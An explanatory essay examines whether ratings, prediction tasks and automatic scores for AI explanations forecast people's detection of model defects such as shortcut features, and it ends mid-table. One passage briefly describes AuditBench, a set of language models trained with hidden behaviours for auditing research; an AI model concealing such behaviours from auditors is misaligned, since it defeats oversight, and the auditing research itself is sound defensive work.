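# Do evaluation scores for AI explanations predict whether people find a model's defects?

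## What would it mean for a score to predict defect detection?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a model behaves as it does. An explanation is any output made for that purpose, such as a heatmap over an image, a list of concepts or a description in words. Researchers score explanations by asking users to rate them, testing whether users can predict the model's next output, or computing a number without any users. People also want explanations to help them find a model's defects, meaning properties that developers or users would correct if they knew of them. Explanations that score well may also be the ones that help people find defects, but few studies have measured both.

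*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) starts from an imagined case. An engineer receives a trained image classifier that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, and a hospital is about to deploy it. The model relies on a hospital tag printed on the X-rays. The tag has no medical connection with arthritis, but if it was correlated with the diagnosis in the training images, a model that reads it will still do well on test images from the same source. Such a feature is a spurious signal, and a model that uses it has learned a shortcut. The engineer has not been told about the shortcut and has to discover it using the model, some X-rays and whatever explanations her software produces.

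The case is realistic. Dartmouth Health describes a study led by its researchers in which models "predicted" with surprising accuracy, from knee X-rays, whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and their outcomes differed significantly between clinical centres, so a model that recognised the centre behind an X-ray could use it as a shortcut. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested classifiers on 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions and found that performance varied from site to site.

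If the engineer suspected the tag, she would hardly need an explanation, because she could paste the tag onto other X-rays and see whether the diagnosis changed. But she would have to suspect the tag before she could think of that test. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives this problem as the main reason for wanting explanations. It argues that nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system may fail, so nobody can write a test for each one, but an explanation may reveal what the tests miss. An auditor, here, is a person or an AI agent who examines a model for defects without knowing in advance which it has.

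### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its influence on the model's output. On images, the scores form a heatmap, also called a saliency map. The knee model's heatmap should be bright over the tag. However, *Mask of Truth*, a study of shortcuts in medical image classifiers, points out that a model can focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature within it.

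Concept scores measure how much an output depends on a concept the user has defined, such as "bone spur". The engineer would have to think to define "hospital tag" as a concept before a score could show that the output depends on it.

Ranked training examples are a list of the training images that most influenced a particular prediction. If most of the images at the top carry a tag, an attentive reader may notice this.

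Synthesised images are pictures that a program generates or alters to show what a model responds to. *RoentMod*, for instance, presents a program that modifies chest X-rays so that investigators can find shortcuts in the models that interpret them.

Some tools for language models read activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) try three of these tools in *AuditBench*, a collection of language models with hidden behaviours. Sparse autoencoders split activations into features that a person can interpret. The logit lens decodes the activations of a middle layer into the words the model would predict at that point. Activation oracles describe activations in ordinary language.

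Heatmaps and ranked examples each explain one prediction on one input, and the engineer picks the input. This limits their use for finding defects she doesn't already know about. If she picks only X-rays without a tag, there is no tag for the heatmaps to mark. The heatmaps could accurately explain every prediction she looked at and still not help her find the defect.

### Three levels of evaluation

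Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted ways of evaluating explanations into three levels, and much of the later literature uses their scheme or a similar one.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the most demanding level of evaluation application-grounded. Experts do a real task, or a shortened version of it, and the experimenter measures how well they do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim list better identification of errors as one outcome to measure. As a baseline, they want to know how much an explanation written by a human helps another human do the same task. For the knee model, an application-grounded study would give real models to the engineers who audit them and count the defects they find. This requires experts' time and models whose defects the experimenter already knows.

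Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations with people, but it simplifies the task so that members of the public can take part. Participants may see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation, they predict how the output would change if someone edited the input or, in Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, say what would have to change to obtain a given output. Forward simulation is appealing as a stand-in for auditing because someone who understands the knee model should be able to predict its outputs. But a participant who assumes that the model reads X-rays properly can also predict most of its outputs correctly, because the tag and the disease agree on most images.

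Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. The researcher picks a formal property, such as the number of features in the explanation or its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what drives the model), and computes a score for it. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated that kind of model. They also accepted it for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical.

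An automatic score is a proxy, so it needs prior validation. The first open problem in Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper is which proxies suit which real applications. They proposed to find out with a large matrix whose rows would be real tasks and whose columns would be explanation methods. Each cell would record how well people did that task with that method. Statistical methods could then identify hidden factors that make some tasks, or some methods, behave alike, much as a film service predicts one person's ratings from other people's. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected the matrix to be expensive because every cell needs its own evaluation in a real application.

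Researchers mostly evaluate explanations without user studies. For *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By that count, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. These percentages are approximate, since the language model agreed with the researchers' own answers in 88% of 25 spot checks, but the gap is too large for such errors to explain. The count left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanations in a project. A little over half had wanted them for debugging, and 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty.

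There is already some evidence that the levels can disagree. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe two projects from their group. In the first, professional fraud analysts judged online transactions, and none of three popular explanation methods improved their decisions compared with seeing only the model's score. In the second, participants in a simplified version of matching papers to peer reviewers saw text highlighted by popular methods. Most believed the highlights helped, but they made significantly worse decisions. Both experiments concern decisions about single cases rather than whether a model is defective, so they bear on the knee engineer only indirectly, but they do show that users can be wrong about whether an explanation helps them.

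Chen and Talwalkar's group also add a step between automatic scores and human studies. They train a second machine learning model on exactly what a participant would see, including the explanation, and test whether it can recover the right answer. In the fraud case, this simulated user's results matched those of the disappointing human study. Success in the simulation means that the explanation contains the information, but a person might still miss it. Chen and Talwalkar recommend the simulation only for choosing which methods to test with people.

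### Predictive validity and its three questions

In psychology, a test's predictive validity is how well its scores forecast a separate outcome that matters. For example, an employer might check whether an aptitude test forecasts job performance. Strictly, the outcome should come later, and a study that collects test and outcome together measures concurrent validity. For explanations, the test may be a questionnaire, a comprehension task or an automatic score, and the outcome is whether people find a model's defects.

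*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, distinguishes two kinds of uplift, the improvement that a tool brings over working without it. Explanation utility is the probability that a person predicts the model correctly with the explanation, minus the probability without it. Debugging utility is the probability that a person fixes an error with the explanation, minus the probability without it. Fixing an error goes a step beyond finding one, but uplift in detection can be defined the same way. A method with high explanation utility won't necessarily have high debugging utility, so researchers have to measure both and compare them.

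"Does the score predict detection?" can mean three different things, depending on what varies.

1. Between methods: do people find more defects with the explanation method that scores better? A developer who has to choose a tool needs this answer.
2. Between people: do those who score better, on a comprehension test for example, find more defects than others who use the same explanation? This matters to an organisation that is choosing or training auditors.
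3. Between models: does a high score on one model carry over to another? Anyone who tests a tool on a model with a planted defect, and then uses it on a real one, assumes that it does.

Evidence on one of these is weak evidence on the others. Suppose that careful participants predict the knee model's output 90% of the time and find the tag half the time, while careless ones manage 60% and 10%. Comprehension then forecasts detection very well between people. Now suppose that a new kind of heatmap raises everybody's prediction score by five points and leaves the detection rates where they were. Between methods the better score is worth nothing, although a study that looked only at differences between participants would have reported a strong link. (An automatic score cannot bear on differences between people at all, since it has no people in it.)

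The assumption researchers most often leave unchecked is probably that a score earned on one model will hold for another. A score describes how a tool did on a particular model, and the tool can do well there because it happens to display that model's kind of defect clearly. A heatmap can mark a tag in the corner of an X-ray far more clearly than it can mark a patient's age, which *RoentMod* lists among the things a model can estimate from a chest X-ray and then misuse. In language models, Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that helped with some of their models often did not help with others trained differently.

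### Hits, false alarms and base rates

A successful auditor finds defects and also avoids reporting them in sound models. The discussion so far has considered only the first requirement, which an auditor could meet by declaring every model defective.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task. Signal detection, a term from the psychology of perception, means deciding whether a faint signal is present among noise. In auditing, the signal is a defect, so a hit is a defective model that the auditor flags, and a false alarm is a sound model that the auditor flags. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), which applies the idea to explanations in recommender systems, gives the standard rates. The hit rate is hits divided by trials with a signal, and the false-alarm rate is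 false alarms divided by trials without one.

How useful these rates are in practice depends on the base rate, the share of all models that are defective. If 5 of 100 models are defective, and auditors with a certain explanation flag 80% of the defective models and 40% of the sound ones, they flag 4 defective models and 38 sound ones. Of the 42 flagged models, a little under 10% are defective.

If the same auditors took part in an experiment in which half of the 100 models were defective, they would flag 40 defective models and 20 sound ones, so two flags in three would be correct. The experiment would be honest, but the auditors would be no better than before, and a reader who expected two flags in three to be correct for real models would be badly wrong. When 5 models in 100 are defective, lowering false alarms also increases the share of flags that are correct more than raising hits does.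 Detecting every defective model, with the false-alarm rate still at 40%, would give 5 defective models among 43 flagged. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 10%, with the hit rate still at 80%, would give 4 among 13 or 14.

Explanations can themselves cause false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues measure false alarms because a heatmap may highlight a tag even when the model ignores it. A study that shows participants only defective models cannot detect false alarms, and it will favour any explanation that makes people suspicious. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on testing how well people catch errors in AI-assisted work, warns that counting only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. It recommends placing true but surprising statements alongside the errors. The equivalent in an auditing study would be to include sound models that look odd.

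Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell defective from sound, called sensitivity, from the amount of evidence a person requires before raising a flag, called the criterion. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and z the function that converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where d′ is the sensitivity and c the criterion. The auditors above, with 80% hits and 40% false alarms, have a d′ of about 1.1. So does an auditor with 43% hits and 10% false alarms. That auditor is no worse at telling the models apart and simply wants more evidence before speaking up. Which of the two a hospital should prefer depends on what a missed defect costs compared with a wasted investigation.

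When explanations are compared, a new one may change users' criterion without changing their sensitivity. If users flag more models as a result, the hit rate goes up and the explanation appears to have helped. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises the same problem with studies of AI-assisted decisions, where the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, do not reveal such a shift. Accuracy is especially misleading when defects are rare. The auditors who caught 4 of the 5 defective models were right about 61 models in 100, while someone who never flagged a model would have been right about 95.

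In a small experiment, d′ can also be infinite. This happens, for example, if an auditor sees four defective models and catches all four, because H is then 1. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also recommends, adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of defective models, so H becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 0.9. False alarms get the same correction. The resulting d′ is usable, but with so few models it depends heavily on the correction.

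### The statistics of comparing few methods

Suppose researchers have run the right experiment, in which five explanation methods each have an automatic score and five groups of people have used them to look for defects.

| Method | Automatic score | Rank | Detection rate | Rank | Squared difference of ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.55 | 1 | 40% | 3 | 4 |
| B | 0.60 | 2 | 30% | 1 | 1 |
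| C | 0.70 | 3 | 50% | 5 | 4 |
| D | 0.80 | 4 | 35% | 2 | 4 |
| E | 0.90 | 5 | 45% | 4 | 1 |

A rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree, from −1 for exactly opposite to 1 for identical. With n methods it is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each method's two ranks. Here S is 14 and n is 5, so the correlation is 1 − 84/120 = 0.30. The ordinary linear correlation, which uses the values instead of their ranks, is 0.33.

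A rank correlation of 0.30 across five detection rates is little evidence of even a weak positive relationship. Five rates can be ordered in 120 ways, and 41 of those orders give a correlation of 0.30 or more. If the score were unrelated to detection, a correlation at least this high would occur by chance about one time in three.

The University of Connecticut's *r Critical Value Table* lists how large a linear correlation must be to count as significant at the conventional 5% level, which a correlation would reach only one time in twenty if there were no real link. The correlation has to exceed about 0.88 with five methods, 0.67 with nine, and 0.44 with twenty. Recruiting more participants does not change these numbers, because each data point is a method. A study with a thousand participants and five heatmap methods still has five data points on whether better-scoring heatmaps help more.

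More participants do make each detection rate less noisy. If 20 people had used each method and each had given one verdict, a rate of 40% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The detection rates in the table range from 30% to 50%, and chance alone could easily produce that spread among five equally good methods.

Noise of this kind shrinks correlations. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise. *Reliability and statistical power* gives the classical formula: the observed correlation equals the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose the true correlation between a score and defect detection is 0.6, and the reliabilities are 0.7 for the score and 0.5 for detection, which often rests on a few yes-or-no verdicts. The researcher can then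 expect to see a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.35. By the Connecticut table, a study would need at least 32 methods for a correlation of that size to reach significance.

With those reliabilities, even a perfect true correlation would appear as only 0.59, well short of the 0.88 needed for significance with five methods. *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* states that a score's predictive validity can never exceed the square root of its reliability and is usually much lower in practice. So when a study of five or nine methods finds no significant link between a score and what people achieve with the explanation, the study may have been too small to detect one. Anyone who uses the score as a proxy for defect detection still needs evidence that the link exists.

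## What do the standard test batteries measure?

Researchers who test explanations on people often take their measures from one battery. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) sets out this battery, which is meant to test whether an explanation of an AI system works. The same four authors revised it in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). Some teams in the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted parts of the battery, as did researchers elsewhere.

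| Part | Who answers | Sample item, paraphrased | Scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goodness checklist | Researchers who did not create the explanation | The explanation has enough detail | Seven yes-or-no answers |
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | Users, after working with the system | The explanation shows me how accurate the system is | Eight ratings from 1 to 5 (seven in the 2023 version) |
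| Curiosity checklist | Users, when they ask for an explanation | The AI surprised me and I want to know what I missed | Number of boxes ticked, out of six |
| Mental model tasks | Users, during or after a task | What will the AI do with this case, and why? | Correct predictions, or overlap with an expert's account |
| Trust scale | Users with considerable experience of the system | I can count on the tool to be right every time | Eight ratings from 1 to 5 |
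| Joint performance | Users working with the AI | Do the job the system is for | Successes, speed, or trials needed to reach a set standard |

### The causal model

Hoffman and colleagues connect these parts with a causal model. A user starts with some instruction, from which she forms a mental model, her understanding of how the AI works. Good and satisfying explanations improve this mental model, which helps her perform better and trust the AI appropriately, including distrusting it where it fails.

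All of this is a hypothesis, as *Measures for explainable AI* acknowledges. The paper describes the model as "deficient for a variety of reasons" as an account of human psychology. It also notes that some researchers treat good performance, or correct predictions of the AI's output, as proof of a good mental model, and it calls for evidence before anyone relies on either assumption.

The model's outcomes do not include finding defects, but that step would fit naturally after the mental model. For example, an engineer who understands that her knee classifier relies on hospital tags has found the defect. A satisfaction score could still be a weak predictor of finding defects. In a simple linear chain, where each step affects only the next, correlations multiply. If satisfaction correlates at 0.5 with the quality of the mental model, and the quality of the mental model correlates at 0.5 with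 finding defects, satisfaction correlates at 0.25 with finding defects.

### Goodness and satisfaction

The goodness checklist and the satisfaction scale contain almost the same statements. The checklist is for outside researchers who judge an explanation on its own, and Hoffman and colleagues report no reliability or validity figures for it. The satisfaction scale is for users, and Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system. *Measures for explainable AI* cautions that a person may feel satisfied while their understanding is fragmentary or wrong.

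The 2018 preprint gives three kinds of evidence for the satisfaction scale. The first concerns its content. At a DARPA meeting, 35 people, mostly computer scientists and other researchers, rated nine draft statements as essential, useful or not necessary for measuring satisfaction. The usual summary of such ratings is the content validity ratio. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, give the standard formula:

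CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2),

where N is the number of experts and nₑ the number who call the item necessary. Hoffman and colleagues were more lenient and also counted experts who chose "useful but not essential". The averages for different groups of experts still came out between 0.43 and 0.60, although the preprint cites 0.50 as the minimum. A ratio of 0.43 means that about 72% of the experts found the average item at least useful. Hoffman and colleagues considered this reasonable agreement for a sample of that size.

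The researchers dropped the statement that the explanation "contains irrelevant details", which many of the experts found confusing. It was the only statement unfavourable to the explanation, so a participant who agrees with all the remaining ones gets a perfect score.

The preprint also reports internal consistency, meaning how closely the answers to different items go together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. If k items have an average correlation of r with each other and vary about equally, then

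alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation between items of 0.71. These figures are hard to reconcile, because eight items with that average correlation would give an alpha of about 0.95. It is also unclear from the preprint whether the answers came from users rating explanations or from the experts rating items. In any case, a high alpha does not show that a scale measures the right thing, since eight rewordings of "I like this explanation" would also have a high alpha.

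A last small experiment tested whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers, rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasting and phone navigation. Experts had produced the good explanations, and the researchers wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, a large difference but, with so few raters, not significant at the conventional 5% level (p < 0.08). The printed F statistic, 0.455, would correspond to a p of about 0.5 and is probably a misprint for 4.55. The average of 42.75 is also too high for a scale of eight items worth up to five points each, which has a maximum of 40, so the volunteers presumably answered a longer version.

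So the experiment is weak evidence that people prefer a careful explanation to a sloppy one. None of the volunteers rated an explanation of a defective system. Two items on the 2018 scale come close to addressing defects: whether the explanation shows how accurate the system is, and whether it lets the user judge when to trust it. But an engineer could agree strongly with both items whether a heatmap had shown her that her model reads the tag or had misled her into thinking the model was sound.

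The scale is still in use, in slightly different versions. *Measures for explainable AI* prints seven items and leaves out the one on when to trust the system. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) keeps that item. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), the eighth item is instead about whether the explanation lets the user know how trustworthy the system is. Totals from seven-item and eight-item versions are not comparable, because their maximums are 35 and 40.

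### Curiosity

The curiosity checklist asks users why they wanted an explanation. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the number of reasons ticked could measure the depth of curiosity, but they report no test of its reliability or validity.

Auditors need curiosity because they have to keep asking questions. Hoffman and colleagues warn that explanations can suppress curiosity, for instance through too much detail, and that this can reinforce a flawed mental model. The checklist is poorly suited to detecting this problem because users fill it in only when they ask for an explanation. If the knee engineer is satisfied after three heatmaps and asks for no more, the checklist won't show which questions she didn't think to ask.

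### Tasks that elicit a mental model

The mental model tasks require users to demonstrate their understanding instead of asking them whether they understand. In the prediction task, which is forward simulation, users predict what the system will do and ideally say how confident they are and why. In retrospection, they describe their reasoning after finishing a task. In diagramming, they draw the system's concepts and the relations between them. In self-explanation, they explain in their own words how the system works.

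Predictions are easy to mark, but the other tasks produce sentences or drawings. The battery scores these by breaking them into propositions and comparing those with an expert's account. For example, an expert explanation of cruise control contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions, one of which is that a magnet sits on the drive shaft. The user's score is the share of these that her account includes.

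This method is weak for finding unknown defects because it uses the expert's account as the answer key. Suppose the expert believes that the knee classifier looks at the space between the bones, when it actually reads the hospital tag. A user who gives the expert's answer gets full marks, while a user who correctly identifies the tag gets none.

As evidence for these tasks, Hoffman and colleagues mostly cite earlier psychology research, some of which shows that different methods can give similar results. They also cite an experiment in which people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well despite misunderstanding it. They therefore recommend using more than one task.

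### Scoring predictions

The simplest way to score a prediction is as right or wrong. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) argue that this loses information. Almost everyone gets the easy cases right and almost nobody gets the hard ones right, so scores on either reveal little about the explanation. The problem grows with the number of possible outputs. In one of their experiments, 86 participants had to predict which of 36 squares an AI would choose in a board game, so a random guess had a 1 in 36 chance of being right.

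They propose giving partial credit based on the AI's own evaluation of its options. Suppose the AI rates each square by its predicted chance of winning minus its predicted chance of losing, in percentage points. It plays a square it rates at 40. One participant had predicted a square that it rates at 38, and another a square that it rates at −20. Both are simply wrong under the usual scoring. "Loss in Value" is

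the AI's value for its own choice − the AI's value for the predicted choice,

which is 2 for the first participant and 60 for the second. "Loss in Rank" uses the AI's ordering of the squares instead of the values. If the two predicted squares came second and tenth in that order, the losses would be 1 and 9. Koujalgi and colleagues also propose a coarser version of the rank score, and a measure of how far the preferences of a whole group of participants overlap with the AI's.

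*Loss in Value*, a 2025 workshop paper by Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, tried the first of these scores on data from 69 people. Each person made 17 predictions about an AI that played an expanded version of tic-tac-toe. About half saw the original explanations and the rest saw a redesigned version. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference between the groups on only one of the 17 predictions, while Loss in Value showed differences on six. Hamid and colleagues identified these differences by looking at plots, so the counts don't show how many were statistically significant.

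The reasons they found for the six differences matter more for auditing. The redesigned version listed the five moves that the AI had rated highest on its previous turn. Over a third of the people who saw this list praised it in their comments, and it helped them on predictions where the game continued much as before. On three other predictions, the latest move had changed the game and made the list obsolete. There, people who had seen the list wrongly chose a listed move significantly more often than people who had never seen it, so a popular explanation made its users worse at predicting the AI when its behaviour changed.

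Partial credit makes prediction scores more sensitive, but the choice of test cases probably matters more for finding defects. Suppose the model always follows the tag, and the tag matches the true diagnosis on 90 of 100 knee X-rays. A participant who diagnoses every knee correctly and assumes the model does too will predict 90 outputs correctly, while one who knows the model follows the tag will predict all 100. If the test used only the ten X-rays where the tag is wrong, they would score 0 and 10. Hoffman and colleagues recommend testing both typical and atypical cases, but an experimenter can deliberately choose those ten only if she already knows about the tag.

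### Trust

Hoffman and colleagues inferred the reliability of their trust scale from its overlap with older trust questionnaires that had proved reliable, rather than measuring it. They "safely assume" content validity for the same reason. *Measures for explainable AI* also presents high Cronbach's alphas as the result of validity analyses of earlier scales, but alpha measures only internal consistency.

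One of the eight statements, "I am wary of the tool", comes from a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) tested that questionnaire with 1,485 people, who rated trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems after watching interactions with them. They used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. The answers did not fit the single dimension that the questionnaire assumes, and fitted two dimensions, trust and distrust, better. A user can therefore be confident in a system and wary of it at the same time. The Hoffman scale has only one item on wariness, so wariness barely affects the total score, although it may be what makes an auditor look further.

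Newer scales also divide trust into parts, but the parts differ from scale to scale. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) finds two factors, one emotional and one cognitive. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) finds four, including perceived risk. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) finds three: trust in the system as a tool, trust in it as something like a partner, and trust based on its transparency.

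These studies do agree that integrity does not form a separate factor, although theories of trust between people treat it as a dimension of its own. In the Chinese survey, the items on integrity grouped with those on competence, and the researchers removed them. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* has one factor for benevolence and integrity together. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their* (2026) checked the structure of an existing trust scale before using it. Benevolence and integrity correlated 0.966, so the researchers stopped treating them as separate. The two factors they kept had alphas of 0.94 and 0.95, so people evidently answer these questions very consistently. But a user who thinks a language model is competent and also suspects it of hiding something may have trouble expressing that on such a scale.

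The largest obstacle to using trust to predict defect detection is that a high trust score is good only if the system is trustworthy. The knee engineer should trust her classifier less once she has noticed the tag. An explanation that led every engineer to the defect would therefore score badly on the trust scale, possibly far worse than one that hid it. Researchers can interpret the score only if they already know whether the model is sound, which is what an auditor is trying to find out.

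### Joint performance

The last part of the battery measures how well the person and the AI do their job together. Hoffman and colleagues suggest counting successes in a fixed time, counting the trials users need to reach a set standard, comparing productivity with current practice, or measuring how easily a user can correct the machine's outputs. They don't provide a fixed test, so they have no reliability figures to report. Each researcher has to choose a task and show that it measures something useful.

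They expect users to rely on an AI appropriately once they have experienced how, when and why it fails. This is plausible for failures that come up in normal use, but a spurious signal may cause very few failures as long as new cases come from the same source as the training data. The engineer could get excellent results with the knee classifier for months, until a hospital with different tags started using it.

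*Measures for explainable AI* suggests that "perhaps the most powerful and direct" evaluation is how readily prospective users adopt the system, though it also says that shallow explanations may be enough to persuade many of them. Adoption would be a misleading measure of auditing, because a hospital that bought the defective classifier because of its heatmaps would count as a success.

### Does any part test for an unknown defect?

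No part of the battery gives users a defective AI and scores whether they find the defect. Three of its tools come close.

In the glitch detector task, people point out what seems wrong in an explanation. The experimenter has to plant the errors in the explanation itself, so an accurate explanation of a defective model contains no errors for people to find.

Hoffman and colleagues also suggest asking users whether, given the explanation, they can imagine situations in which the system would make errors or bad decisions. The knee engineer could answer that the model might fail at a hospital without tags. Experimenters could turn this question into a test of detection by asking it about both defective and sound models and checking the answers against the known defects. Hoffman and colleagues present the question as a way to learn what users think and do not include such scoring.

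The third tool comes from a group of experiments that *Measures for explainable AI* cites as good examples of eliciting mental models. Participants watched replays of a strategy game between two software agents, and in one experiment they had to describe an agent's reasoning errors. This is the closest of the three tools to an audit, but participants could tell from the question that there were errors to find, whereas an auditor has to work out whether there are any.

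### The System Causability Scale and the Silva questionnaire

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, offer a shorter alternative, the System Causability Scale. They define causability as how far an explanation gives a user causal understanding effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily. The scale has ten statements, modelled on a popular software usability questionnaire. Users rate each statement from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum divided by 50. The lowest possible score is 0.2, and a user who is neutral on every statement gives 0.6.

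The paper's only illustration is one doctor's rating of one tool for estimating the risk of heart disease, which came to 0.86. It includes no reliability or validity data. The first statement to be rated is that the data included all relevant known causal factors. A doctor might agree with this about the knee classifier, because the statement doesn't cover whether the model also uses something irrelevant, such as a tag.

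Attanasio and Mortezapour translated the scale into Italian and had 15 experts judge its content. They dropped the statement that most people would learn to understand the explanations quickly, because its content validity ratio was 0.08, below the minimum of 0.49 for 15 experts. They reworded three other statements. Five students tried out the wording in interviews. The researchers did not test whether the same person would give similar answers at a later date, so they advise caution.

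The questionnaire in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) is supported by much more data than these two scales. It has 30 statements, each rated from 1 to 7, so totals run from 30 to 210. Some statements are negative, such as one that the user could not figure out how the agent reached its suggestions. The researchers tested the questionnaire on 286 people, who answered 14 multiple-choice questions about imaginary characters. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question, and five of its suggestions were wrong. Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none, and the researchers wrote all the explanations themselves.

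The questionnaire score correlated 0.56 with a separate trust questionnaire and 0.15 with the number of correct answers. Silva and colleagues take both correlations as support for their questionnaire. The correlation with trust is fairly strong, but the same people gave both ratings at the end of the same session, and a generally favourable impression would raise both. The correlation with accuracy is statistically significant but tiny, accounting for about 2% of the variation. Participants also saw the correct answer and their running total after every question, before they filled in the questionnaire. Those who knew they were doing well may have rated the explanations more kindly, which would be a simpler reason for the correlation than better understanding.

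Both correlations are across participants, and there was much less evidence of a relationship across kinds of explanation. Explanations that give a probability for each answer scored significantly lower than every other kind, but participants who saw them were not significantly less accurate. Trust did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation. The questionnaire score also did not predict how often participants accepted the agent's advice, whether right or wrong.

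The questionnaire probably measures something besides the explanations, perhaps people's opinion of the agent or of their own performance. People who saw no explanations gave an average score of 158, well above the scale's midpoint of 120, while those who saw probabilities gave 145. Of the seven kinds of explanation, only counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the agent to choose its second most likely answer, scored significantly higher than no explanation.

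Silva and colleagues also derived a 14-item version with three subscales, for transparency, usability and simulatability (whether users feel able to reproduce the agent's reasoning). The subscales' alphas are between 0.81 and 0.83, but they come from the same participants whose answers determined which items to keep, which tends to inflate them. The researchers left validation to future work.

The experiment also cannot support any conclusion about auditing. Participants were told that a different agent was advising them on each question, so they could notice a wrong suggestion but could not discover a recurring defect in any one model.

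### Do ratings distinguish understanding from liking?

The batteries list understanding, satisfaction and trust as separate qualities, but people's ratings of them may not be independent. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), satisfaction rose with ratings of how feasible, consistent, complete and trustworthy the explanations were.

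The design of *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) makes such ratings especially hard to separate. Its 166 participants compared two ways of explaining why a classifier had called a product review fake or genuine. One highlighted words, and the other was a short text by a language model. Participants marked on a five-point scale which of the two was easier to understand, more satisfying, more trustworthy and so on. Because every rating compared the same two explanations, a general preference for one could push all the ratings in the same direction.

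The texts in that study followed the cues that ordinary shoppers had described in interviews. The researchers did not try to reproduce the classifier's internal logic, and they argue that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people make sense of a decision. Yet for one of the understandability items, participants chose which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. The classifier had judged every review in the study correctly, so participants never rated an explanation of a mistake. Users may well like an explanation that matches what they already believe, but it will leave out any cue the model uses that no user would think of.

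## Do the different measures agree with one another?

Researchers who collect only one measure usually hope that it can stand in for the rest. A questionnaire would be enough if people who like an explanation also predict the model's behavior well and can state the rule the model follows, because all three measures would then forecast defect detection about equally well. If the measures disagree, they can't all be good forecasts. For example, if users rate one heatmap method highest but predict the model best with another, at most one of these measures can correctly predict which method helps people find more defects.

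Two measures that are uncorrelated across people can both predict how well those people find defects, but the squares of their correlations with finding defects cannot add up to more than 1. If prediction accuracy correlated at 0.9 with finding defects, an uncorrelated rating could correlate at no more than 0.44. Both could correlate at 0.7 if each reflected a different skill that auditors need. Two measures can also agree with each other when neither helps predict who finds defects.

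### Heatmaps of known correctness

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected ratings, predictions and descriptions of the rule from the same 200 people. They also controlled how correct the explanations were, which researchers usually have to estimate.

Participants had to predict whether an AI would put a curve in Class A or Class B. Each curve was a random walk of 200 points, with a 30-point peak (Class A) or valley (Class B) added at any position. The random walk had its own peaks and valleys of about the same size, so without help participants could hardly tell which one had been added. A heatmap over the curve marked the place, but participants still had to check whether it was a peak or a valley.

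Baer and colleagues simulated the AI's decisions instead of training a model, so they knew the rule exactly and could make the heatmaps wrong by a chosen amount. About a quarter of the participants saw heatmaps centred on the peak or valley. For the others, the researchers shifted the highlighted region sideways, without changing how it looked, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right place. Each participant made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 test predictions without it, where guessing would be right half the time.

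| Heatmap correctness | Participants | Mean prediction accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
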